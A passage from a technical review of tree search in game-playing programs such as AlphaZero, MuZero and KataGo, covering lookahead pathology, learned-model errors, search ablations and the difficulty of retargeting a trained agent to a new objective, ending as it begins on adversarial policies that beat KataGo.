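In the early 1980s Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial board-splitting games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews this work, which named the effect lookahead pathology. The standard construction makes each finished position a win or a loss independently of its neighbours. Suppose a position has 30 moves and all of them lose. If an evaluation function mislabels each losing move as a win 2 percent of the time, then 45 percent of the time at least one move will look like a win, and minimax will wrongly score the position as a win. Each extra layer of search adds chances for such mistakes.

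Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that deeper search harms decisions most when positions have many moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation has few distinct levels. Most real games avoid this problem because a good position usually has good neighbours, but the same work found it in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah.

Search traps cause a different problem for tree search in chess. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied these positions, in which the opponent has a short forced win. Suppose that after a tempting move, 34 of the opponent's 35 replies leave the program at +0.3 and the last one wins for the opponent, for a value of −1. Minimax rates the move at −1. Averaging over equal visits to each reply gives +0.26, which falls only as the search visits the winning reply more often. A good prior directs the search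 to the refutation early. A prior trained for another objective may not, because the new objective changes which replies count as refutations.

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether a larger search budget can make tree search worse. They ran UCT, an older form of tree search without a policy prior, on artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss. When the player to move can win, one move always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability they call the critical rate. For each setting, they generated 500 games and ran 10 to 100,000 simulations, sampling position evaluations from the distribution of those produced by the chess program Stockfish. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse move choices in every setting. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and exploration was strong, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

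Averaging explains the result. With ten moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the right move leads to a won position and the wrong move to a lost one. One move deeper, all the positions below the right move are wins, but so are 90 percent of those below the wrong move. The gap shrinks to 1 percentage point after another move and 0.1 after the next. A search that spreads its visits evenly therefore compares two nearly identical averages. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this can happen even if every evaluation is perfect. The proof requires a very large exploration constant, about 6,200 for a budget of 800, but the experiments showed the effect at far lower values.

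They also estimated critical rates in chess, using deep Stockfish searches as a stand-in for the truth. About 40 to 50 percent of the sampled positions had a rate above 0.9. This suggests that chess is vulnerable, but they did not test whether search gets worse in chess, and AlphaZero's prior protects its search by concentrating visits on a few moves. A prior that is nearly flat, or favours the wrong moves, gives less protection. The critical rate also depends on the objective. A pawn-keeper that loses one pawn can still save the other seven, so a single mistake rarely loses them all.

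### Learned models and the best depth

MuZero's search adds another source of error, because each imagined step starts from the result of the last. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the lookahead bound to this case. The loss is at most

2/(1 − γ^h) · [ C + ε_p/2 + γ^h · ε ]

where C = ε_m · (R · Σ t·γ^t + h·γ^h·V), and the sum runs from t = 0 to h − 1. The new symbols are:

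- ε_m, the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state, from 0 to 1
- ε_p, the amount by which the search falls short of the best plan according to the model
- R and V, the highest possible reward per step and the highest possible estimate

The value error fades with depth as before, while C grows. Take a task with a single reward of 1 at the end, so that R and V are both 1. With γ = 0.99, a value error of 0.05 and a perfect planner, the bound is:

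| Depth h | Model error 0.0001 | Model error 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| 35 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 120 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 1.84 | 0.19 |

The best depth is about 35 with the worse model and about 120 with the better one. These depths shouldn't be taken literally. The denominator 1 − γ^h suits a program that carries out its whole plan before planning again. For a program that replans after every move, the safe choice is 1 − γ, which lowers the best depths to 5 and 50. If rewards arrive at every step and V is R/(1 − γ), the highest value the discount allows, C grows too slowly for there to be a best depth. In a deterministic game such as chess, one wrong prediction anywhere sets ε_m to 1 and makes the bound useless.

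Experimental results also conflict. Hamrick and colleagues point out that long imagined sequences hurt performance in some studies, while MuZero kept improving with deeper search. One possible reason is that MuZero's prior keeps the search near familiar actions. Once a new objective leads the search elsewhere, it may choose actions that are arbitrarily bad in the real environment, as *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) warns.

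### Search that tracks its own uncertainty

A natural remedy is to have the search estimate how reliable each value is. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* passes the model's uncertainty up the tree along with the values. During training, it uses this uncertainty as a bonus so that the agent explores states where the model is uncertain. A program that has to play well immediately could instead subtract the uncertainty as a penalty.

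*Consistent Variance Estimation for Q-Function Estimators in Finite-Horizon MDP Tree Search* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual formula understates the variance of a move's average value because it treats simulations as independent, and that running more simulations doesn't remove the discrepancy. The paper's replacement formula adds up the uncertainty from rewards, chance events and values deeper in the tree. It improved tree search on inventory control and on matching kidney donors to patients. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) instead reduces the variance by mixing two estimates of each value. Both methods deal with noise, but neither would detect consistent errors in the network.

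Other methods vary the search depth. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) chooses it state by state, and suggests that with a learned model the chosen depth could reflect how much to trust the values (short lookahead) or the model (long lookahead). *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (2019) plans further ahead when several value networks disagree or when the Bellman error is large. The Bellman error is the gap between a network's estimate for a state and the rewards that follow plus its estimate for a later state.

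Only the Bellman error is much use when the objective changes. *Adaptive Online Planning* reports that it rises in a changing world, while disagreement among the networks does not. Several networks trained to predict who will win a chess game can agree with one another and all be wrong about how many pawns will be left. The Bellman error would reveal this quickly if the program lost points for each pawn as it disappeared. If pawns counted only at the end, the old estimates would stay consistent with one another through the middle of the game, and the Bellman error would reveal the problem only where the search reached a finished position.

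## Experiments: playing strength with and without search

AlphaZero's network can play without tree search by choosing the move with the highest prior. Comparing its strength with the full program's shows how much of that strength comes from searching when choosing a move. If the network alone plays almost as well, then the search code, the part a programmer can edit directly, contributes little.

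### Go, Atari and chess

Playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict their results. A player 200 points ahead should win about 75 percent of games. Silver and colleagues rated the final version of AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and its raw network, without search, at 3,055. The 2,130-point gap implies that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, but this figure is an extrapolation because the ratings come from a tournament that included programs of intermediate strength.

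AlphaGo Zero's network was still a strong player without search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, using full search on 176 graphics processors, had a rating of 3,144. By the same formula, it would win only about five games in eight against this network.

Search alone doesn't account for the 2,130 points either. Silver and colleagues also trained several network designs on the same fixed set of self-play games and compared them using the same search. Replacing the older design with a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, gained over 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks gained about another 600, partly because the merged network runs faster.

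Search during play matters much less in Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's average score over 57 games rose only slightly with the search budget and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior. In Ms. Pacman, MuZero with search stayed ahead of the raw network throughout training, but by much less than in Go.

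Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the gain in Atari may be small because the learned model is less accurate there than in Go, or because the prior already captures most of the benefit of search. When Hamrick and colleagues let MuZero search with the real simulator instead of its learned model, the median gain over seven tasks was only about 2 percentage points. This supports the second explanation for most of those tasks, although the gain in Ms. Pacman was much larger.

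Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a chess tournament among programs with and without search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The tournament included Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero. The researchers also gave each program 10,000 puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right.

| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
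|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | policy prior alone | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | value network alone | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | policy prior alone | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | value network alone | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |

Compared with the prior alone, 400 simulations add 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. Playing from the value network alone takes just one step of lookahead, in which the program rates the position after each legal move, and this adds 215 of those points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. Leela's value network alone comes within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network can replace most of a weaker program's search.

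Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network, a transformer (the design behind language models) with 270 million parameters. It learned from 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, which is itself a search program. Without search, it reached ratings of 2,299 in the tournament and 2,895 in blitz games against humans on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues call the second rating grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) reject that label because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested such networks at slow time controls.

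The network also had trouble finishing won games. When many moves had an estimated winning chance near 100 percent, it could switch between winning plans and never deliver mate. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 percent.

Recent results show a similar pattern with larger budgets. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a program rated 1,658 when it plays from its policy prior alone and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations, which take under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in simulations added only 137 points. The strongest chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. A better network still helps at this level. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports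 that a new network design added more than 100 points to Leela and led to tournament victories over Stockfish, whereas major engine releases rarely gain more than 50 points.

### Which uses of search matter most

Besides choosing moves in finished play, MuZero's search chooses the moves in its training games and supplies the targets for the prior. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off separately, in eight tasks:

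- Acrobot, in which the agent swings up and balances a two-part pendulum
- Cheetah and Humanoid, in which it makes simulated bodies run and stand
- the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman
- Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets
- Go on a 9×9 board

Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100. The baseline, which looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets and always acted from the prior, reached a median of 46.7. The next table shows the results of adding deeper search during training. None of these versions searched at test time.

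| Task | Search for choosing training moves only | Search for training targets only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 109.4 | 91.9 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 104.9 | 67.6 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 75.7 | 88.8 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 57.7 | 46.0 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 86.2 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 34.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | 27.7 | −0.1 | 32.6 |
| Median | 66.7 | 68.5 | 90.3 |

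Using search throughout training raised the median from 46.7 to 90.3, and searching at test time added the last 9.7 points. In six of the eight tasks, the agent kept at least 87 percent of its score when it stopped searching after training.

Acrobot and Go were the exceptions. Against a Go program of strong amateur level, the agent won 40 percent of its games without search and 72 percent with 150 simulations per move. In Acrobot, search tripled the score from 203 to 620. The normalised scores understate the loss from removing search in Sokoban, where the agent failed five times as many puzzles without search (15 percent) as with it (3 percent).

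During training, search can choose MuZero's moves or supply its learning targets, and the two uses suit different tasks. When search only chose moves, the agent solved nothing in Sokoban but got its best scores in Hero and Minipacman. When search only supplied targets, the agent earned no reward in Acrobot unless it also learned to predict observations. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that without these predictions, the learned model was too poor to trace rewards back to the actions that caused them.

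Schrittwieser and colleagues used a different test of how much search helps training. In Ms. Pacman, they removed MuZero's search and replaced its training objective with that of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action directly from experience. With the same network size and amount of training, this version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

Training searches can be very small. In Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned to play well with 6 simulations per move, fewer than the 8 available actions, although larger budgets gave better results. Hamrick and colleagues found that even two simulations were sometimes enough in that game. They also limited the depth of the tree during training and then tested the network without search. Trees two moves deep produced reasonable players even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in Go, had no clear effect in Cheetah,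 Humanoid and Hero, and made the agent worse in Minipacman.

These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to give a finished agent a new objective by editing its search. In most of the tasks, search contributes most during training. An objective introduced after training can affect only the search the agent runs during play, unless engineers retrain the network.

### Trading training for search

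Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a better-trained network can replace in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones to connect their own sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then tested 9×9 players with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about 15 times less compute at test time to play equally well.

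For example, suppose a player needs a tree of 225 nodes per move. If each network evaluation takes the same amount of compute, ten times as much training would cut this to 15 nodes, and a hundred times as much would cut it to a single node, which is raw network play. A program is trained only once but has to search at every move. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, and suggests that it needs less at all because a search only has to improve play in one position, while training has to improve it across all of them.

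Much of the training compute in this trade itself went to search, because each of Jones's networks learned from games with a 64-node search at every move. A 9×9 Hex board is also small enough for the best agents to match perfect play after a few hours of training on one graphics card. In chess or full-size Go, a single evaluation by a network of practical size may never be enough.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared search with perfect play in Go. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and uses an extended version of AlphaZero's method. They chose endgames that divide into separate regions, because an exact solver can find every winning move in them. They tested a small, weak network and a large, strong one.

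| Network | Simulations | 22 hard textbook problems | 126 mostly easier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | none | 40.0% | 78.4% |
| Weak | 100 | 43.6% | 84.0% |
| Strong | none | 58.2% | 94.3% |
| Strong | 100 | 73.6% | 98.3% |

The strong network without search did better than the weak network with 100 simulations. On the hard problems, the weak network reached only about 60 percent even with 102,400 simulations, roughly matching the strong network's raw play. By Husna and Müller's timings, the strong network took about 50 times as long per simulation. The weak network's search therefore used as much computing time as about 2,000 evaluations by the strong network to roughly match the result of a single strong-network evaluation.

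With the strong network, accuracy rose and then fell as the search budget grew. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 simulations but switched to a losing move in longer searches. Its value estimates were as high for the losing moves as for the winning ones, so further simulations couldn't separate them. In full matches against the solver, with 500 simulations per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8 percent of games that started from the easier positions.

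Husna and Müller also applied a stricter standard, which counts only winning moves with the largest local gain. In 345 positions where other moves also win, the strong network without search always picked a winning move, but it met the stricter standard only 72.8 percent of the time. A search of 100 simulations raised this to 73.8 percent. The weak network improved more, from 55.1 to 68.1 percent. Search can therefore improve play by a standard it was not given, but here it did so mainly when the network was weak.

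*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* makes a similar comparison for chess. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the final network, has a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 simulations, 378 points below the final network with the same number. Increasing the simulations from 10,000 to 100,000 raised the small network's rating by 176 points. Even if every further tenfold increase added as much, it would need more than a hundred times as many simulations to match the final network's rating at 100,000.

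### Lookahead inside the network

Switching off the tree search may not remove all lookahead, because the network might do some of its own. Working out a few likely replies internally would help the prior match the visit shares of a search. A network with many layers could do this calculation, because each layer can build on the results of the one before.

Good results on puzzles are consistent with this but don't prove it. The Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues studied solves 77 percent of their mate-in-four puzzles in one pass, without search. It could be calculating the moves or recognising patterns that usually lead to mate. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count constant. The 2-layer network solved 54.7 percent of the puzzles, the 4-layer network solved 40.5 percent, and the networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved about 80 percent. They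 note that deeper networks may be able to carry out more steps of a search-like computation, but extra layers could also help with recognising patterns.

Studies of a network's internal activity give more direct evidence. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied one of Leela's transformers, and Miłosz and colleagues summarise the result as evidence of learned lookahead to future optimal moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) re-examines the same 15-layer network and argues that learned priors override the lookahead. Miłosz and colleagues describe such a pattern, citing Sandmann and colleagues (2025). In puzzles with a single winning move, the middle layers often find that move, but the final layer ranks a safer positional move above it. Intervening on the network's internal activity reversed this in most of the affected cases.

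A wrong move in raw network play therefore doesn't show that the network failed to identify the right one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports a small test in which a later Leela network, playing without search, won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100.

Internal lookahead would make the networks more capable but no easier to retarget. A programmer can replace the line of code that scores finished games, but can't do the same for a calculation spread across a network's layers. Any such lookahead developed because it helped predict which moves a search for wins would visit. These studies don't test whether it could serve another objective without retraining.

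### What removing the search can establish

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure how well the rest works without it. With search removed, AlphaGo Zero's network still plays Go at about the level of a program that beat a professional. The ablation doesn't show where the network's skill came from. Its prior learned from the results of searches in 29 million games, so the raw network is strong largely because of earlier search.

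The results also can't be split neatly into a share for the network and a share for the search, because how much each part contributes depends on which others are present. In Sokoban, an agent that used search only to choose training moves scored 0, yet adding this use of search to an agent that already used search for its targets raised the score from 69.4 to 88.1. When Hamrick and colleagues had MuZero search without its prior, it played far worse than the prior did alone.

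Raw network play may also understate what the network has learned. Leela's prior was built to guide a search, which needs several good candidate moves, but raw play uses only the top one. Miłosz and colleagues found that the correct move was the network's second choice in 71 percent of the puzzles it failed. They then trained the network further for play without search. After about 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, and the share of mate-in-four puzzles from 77 to 81 percent, with no loss of playing strength. The further training did not help on puzzles where the original prior for the correct move was below about 0.05.

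A version trained only on puzzles improved most at solving them but lost about 260 Elo in games. Training for only one measure can therefore improve it while worsening another, even when the two are closely related.

The main limitation of these ablations for retargeting is that they kept the original objective. AlphaGo Zero's raw network has a rating of 3,055 when playing Go to win. If the aim were to finish with as many stones as possible on the board, the raw network would choose the same moves, because its input would not have changed. Search adds 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, but that gain does not measure how much search would help under the new aim.

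## Experiments: searching beyond what the networks were trained on

A search with a new objective will often try moves that the old policy avoided. Few such moves appeared in training, so the networks' predictions about them may be wrong whatever the objective. Several experiments test this problem separately by keeping the original objective and changing the search so that it reaches positions that were less common in training.

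### A different search algorithm

Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search in trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. This search does not use the policy prior. It backs up the highest value found below an action instead of the average, and the agent plays the action with the highest value instead of the one with the most visits.

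Scores collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search. They also collapsed when the search used the real simulator instead of the learned model, so the learned model was not the main cause. With the simulator, every position and reward in the search was correct, and the value network was the only learned component still in use.

In Sokoban, which has five actions, a breadth-first search with five simulations tries each action once and plays the one that leads to the highest value. Even this small search did substantially worse than playing from the network without search. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the value network makes larger errors after actions that the policy rarely chooses. Breadth-first search tries those actions as often as the good ones, so one position with an overestimated value can decide the move.

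The experiment changed three things at once, so the missing prior may not account for the whole collapse. In a chess tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, by contrast, AlphaZero played better with one step of lookahead over every legal move than from its prior alone. Hamrick and colleagues left Go out of this test, so it is unclear whether board games are an exception.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in simulated robots. It compares TD-MPC2, which normally searches before it acts, with MR.Q, an agent of similar design that acts directly from its policy network. TD-MPC2's search is simpler than MuZero's. It samples sequences of three actions, scores each by its predicted rewards plus a value estimate for the final state, and samples again around the best ones.

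On the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks, this search helped TD-MPC2 on almost every task and consistently hurt MR.Q. Prediction accuracy did not explain the difference. On the task of making a humanoid stand, MR.Q's value predictions had an average error of 4 and TD-MPC2's had an average error of 41, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points out of a possible 1,000 and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

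Chang and colleagues trace the harm to overestimated values. MR.Q's value function learns to rate the actions of the policy network, but once search chooses the actions, the training data come from different behaviour. Adding search inflated the value estimates in nearly every environment. Search helped MR.Q in only one environment, which also had the least overestimation. This is a correlation, but it fits the collapse that Hamrick and colleagues saw with a perfect simulator.

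### Larger search budgets

With a larger budget, the same tree search can also reach unfamiliar positions, because the imagined sequences are longer and the search tries moves with low priors.

Hamrick and colleagues trained their agents with 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban and 50 in the other five tasks tested. They then let the trained agents use up to 625 per move. Scores improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban, fell in Minipacman, and showed no clear trend in the other tasks. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than when the same agents used their normal number of simulations.

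They also trained Minipacman agents on only 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them in new ones. When the agents searched with the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, and scores did not begin to decline until 3,125 simulations. Even with the simulator, though, scores levelled off far below those of agents trained on the new type of maze. Correct rules therefore made up for only part of what the value network and the prior had not learned, even though the objective was the same in every maze.

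Larger search budgets do less harm in board games. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on five games with 16 or 18 simulations per move, then tested it with up to thousands. Its play kept improving as the budget grew in 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row). In Pong, it got the maximum score with any budget. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, its scores fell once the budget reached thousands of simulations.

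### Where the learned model is accurate

He and colleagues measured which action sequences MuZero's learned model predicts well. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land, and 20 on Breakout. All three tasks were deterministic, so a sequence of actions from a given state has a single true outcome. For a sequence of h actions, they defined the model's error as

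| Σ γ^k · r_k − Σ γ^k · r̂_k |

where both sums run from k = 0 to h − 1, r_k is the real reward at step k, r̂_k the predicted reward, and γ the discount. The value network plays no part in this measure.

The first experiment tested the model on the actions that MuZero itself would choose. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to 10 steps, or 5 in Breakout, even though MuZero's training had covered predictions of exactly these lengths. So the learned model was not value equivalent even for the policy that had generated its training data.

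The next test covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two tasks. Cart Pole has two actions, so there were 256 sequences from each state. He and colleagues ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them, and found that the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This held in all three tasks and at every stage of training they examined, and seemed to become clearer as training went on.

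They also saved copies of each agent during training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps.

Later policies were generally better, but an early model could not reliably predict that they would perform better. A search that relies on such a model is unlikely to find the improvement. The same problem would apply to a policy for a new objective, which may differ more from anything in the training data than an agent's later policy differs from its earlier one.

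### Search without the prior

He and colleagues then tested whether the learned model is good enough to plan with. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the value network from MuZero's search and evaluated new positions with random rollouts inside the model. They ran this search with the original prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. For comparison, they repeated both searches with the true model of the environment.

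| Task | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, original prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | some success, but far below the true model | better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | complete failure | better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | complete failure | no better than the prior alone |

A prior helps any search by reducing the number of sequences to try. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads forward and the others lead to a dead end. If a search samples 1,000 random sequences of h actions, the probability that at least one of them avoids the dead end is

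1 − (1 − 1/10^h)^1000

This is 63 percent for three actions and about one in ten million for ten, even with a perfect model and value function.

If the prior only saved time, running more simulations should make up for its absence. The gap between the two priors shrank quickly with more simulations when the search used the true model, but not when it used the learned one. He and colleagues conclude that the prior also keeps MuZero's search among actions whose outcomes the model predicts well. They checked this in Cart Pole, using agents from early in training. The model's prediction errors were smaller for sequences that the search explored under the original prior than for those it explored under a uniform one.

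The penalty that Grill and colleagues derived for departing from the prior therefore also protects MuZero from errors in its own model. An engineer who keeps the old prior when retargeting the agent keeps the search where the model is accurate, which is also where the agent pursued its old objective. Flattening the prior lets the search reach the actions that the new objective requires, but the model's predictions about those actions are the least reliable.

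AlphaZero avoids this particular dilemma because its search uses the true rules. In principle, it could also replace the value network with random rollouts. Nothing in that search would be learned from the old objective, so changing the scoring rule would be enough to retarget it. However, it would play worse. The Go programs that relied on random rollouts before AlphaGo reached only amateur level.

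These results come from three tasks, two of them very simple, and from MuZero in its standard form. He and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to versions with additional training losses. Their error measure also concerns the original rewards, so it doesn't show how well one could predict a different reward from the same hidden states.

### What the hidden states contain

MuZero's hidden states give some idea of why its predictions drift. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small agents on Cart Pole and on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. MountainCar's state consists of the car's position and speed. The representation function largely preserved this two-dimensional layout, although nothing in the loss required it to, and stretched it so that states with similar values lay close together.

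They then traced one successful run through the hidden states in two ways. The first used the representation function to encode each real observation. The second encoded only the initial observation and applied the dynamics function for every later action. The two paths described the same events but diverged into different regions. MuZero's loss allows this because it compares only rewards, values and policies.

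The mismatch did not necessarily lead to bad decisions. De Vries and colleagues also tested agents that saw the real state only at intervals and relied on their own predictions in between. All versions solved MountainCar when they saw the real state every ten steps, although they had been trained to predict only three steps ahead. One version, trained with an extra loss that pulled the two paths together, succeeded even with 200 steps between observations, the length of a full episode. The test used a single training run of each version, on a task where the agent was following a familiar route.

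Guei and colleagues examined larger agents by training a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from a hidden state. The decoded Go and Gomoku boards were accurate for positions typical of late training, but stones were blurred or misplaced for positions from the beginning of training, which the final agent no longer encountered. Predicting further ahead also blurred the boards, noticeably so after 20 moves. Atari screens deteriorated faster, especially small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even when the hidden state came directly from the real screen. The agent still played well, so the hidden state may have contained information that the decoder missed.

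They also decoded a Gomoku search tree, in which some branches put a stone on an occupied point or continued after the game was over. The decoded boards for these positions were blurred. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the value still correctly indicated a win for Black. Values generally stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game. Training had taught the network to keep predicting the same winner after a game ended, but it did not similarly require the network to preserve other facts about the final position that a new objective might depend on, such as the number of stones on the board.

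Deeper search still helps in Go even though individual predictions get worse with depth, and Guei and colleagues point to averaging as the reason. In 9×9 Go, the average value over 15 or 30 successive imagined positions was much more accurate than the value of a single one, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors all went in the same direction. Guei and colleagues show that tree search converges to the best move if the average error shrinks to zero, but they base that assumption on measurements from games that their agents had played. The assumption may fail when a new objective systematically leads the search to positions that the network overrates.

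### Remedies

The most common remedy is a consistency loss, the penalty on inaccurate hidden states that EfficientZero added to MuZero. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) justify it in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* by arguing that MuZero's usual training signals carry too little information about the environment. A reward is one number, nearly always zero in many games, while a hidden state contains at least a few hundred numbers to compare. After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero's mean score on a standard set of Atari games was 194 percent of the human score, and its median was 109 percent.

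The benefit seems to depend on how much other information training provides. Ye and colleagues found the consistency loss critical in most environments with image input and little data. De Vries and colleagues found that a similar loss sped up learning in MountainCar, where rewards are rare, but not in Cart Pole, where they are frequent. When Guei and colleagues varied the weights of the consistency and decoder losses in Go and Breakout, playing strength showed no clear trend, although the consistency loss made the decoded Breakout screens much clearer. A more faithful model may therefore matter little for the original objective and still be useful for a new one, but none of these experiments tested that.

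EfficientZero also predicts the sum of the rewards along a path instead of each reward separately, which reduces the error that builds up in long sequences. In Pong, for example, it is hard to predict the exact frame in which a player will lose a point but easy to predict that the player will lose it soon. Predicting the sum makes retargeting harder, however, because the network outputs a running total of the old rewards.

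Another correction applies to models that draw their predictions at random. Voelcker and colleagues proved that losses like MuZero's are flawed for such models. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. A model that reproduces these odds is wrong half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an error of only 0.25, so training favours it over the true one. Subtracting the variance of the model's predictions from the loss removes this advantage, because the variance is 0.25 for the first model and 0 for the second. Standard MuZero uses a deterministic model, which this flaw does not affect.

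To counter overestimated values, Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and used the lowest of the ten estimates, both in training and during search. The resulting agent, MRS.Q, also includes a few smaller changes. Using two value functions instead of ten lowered its score on the Gym tasks by 0.63, a large drop.

| Benchmark | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
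| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Gym scores are relative to an older algorithm, and the others are in thousands of points. With the lowest estimate, search became an advantage on three of the four benchmarks. The method makes the agent cautious about actions on which the ten functions disagree, and these tend to be unfamiliar. Under a new objective, it would therefore have the same drawback as the correction Hallak and colleagues proposed.

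The exploration bonus in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* has the opposite effect. An agent with this bonus solved versions of Deep Sea, an exploration puzzle with rare rewards, that ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero practically could not solve. This kind of exploration could help an agent collect the data it lacks for a new objective, but it would require further training.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models, describes compounding error as still a central problem and notes that the error grows faster than linearly with the horizon. Many systems therefore search less far ahead. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026), for example, draws its candidate actions from the policy and keeps the tree shallow to keep errors from accumulating. Both precautions make the search depend more on the old policy and value network, which is a disadvantage once the objective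 changes.

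## Experiments: opponents trained to exploit Go programs

Both a program's own search and an opponent can lead it into positions that its networks misjudge. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary won 97 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to be stronger than any human, yet the adversary loses to amateurs. KataGo was playing for its original objective with its normal search, so the experiment tests how well search copes with an error in the networks.

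### Training the adversary

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, rather than against itself as AlphaZero does, and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search also differed from AlphaZero's by sampling KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy prior, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters.

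The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it first trained against early versions of KataGo without search. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one with a larger search budget.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of its games against the raw network. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, stones that a human would treat as dead still count until someone captures them. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory and waited for KataGo to pass. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early, which stopped this strategy completely. They trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's training had taken.

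### The cyclic group

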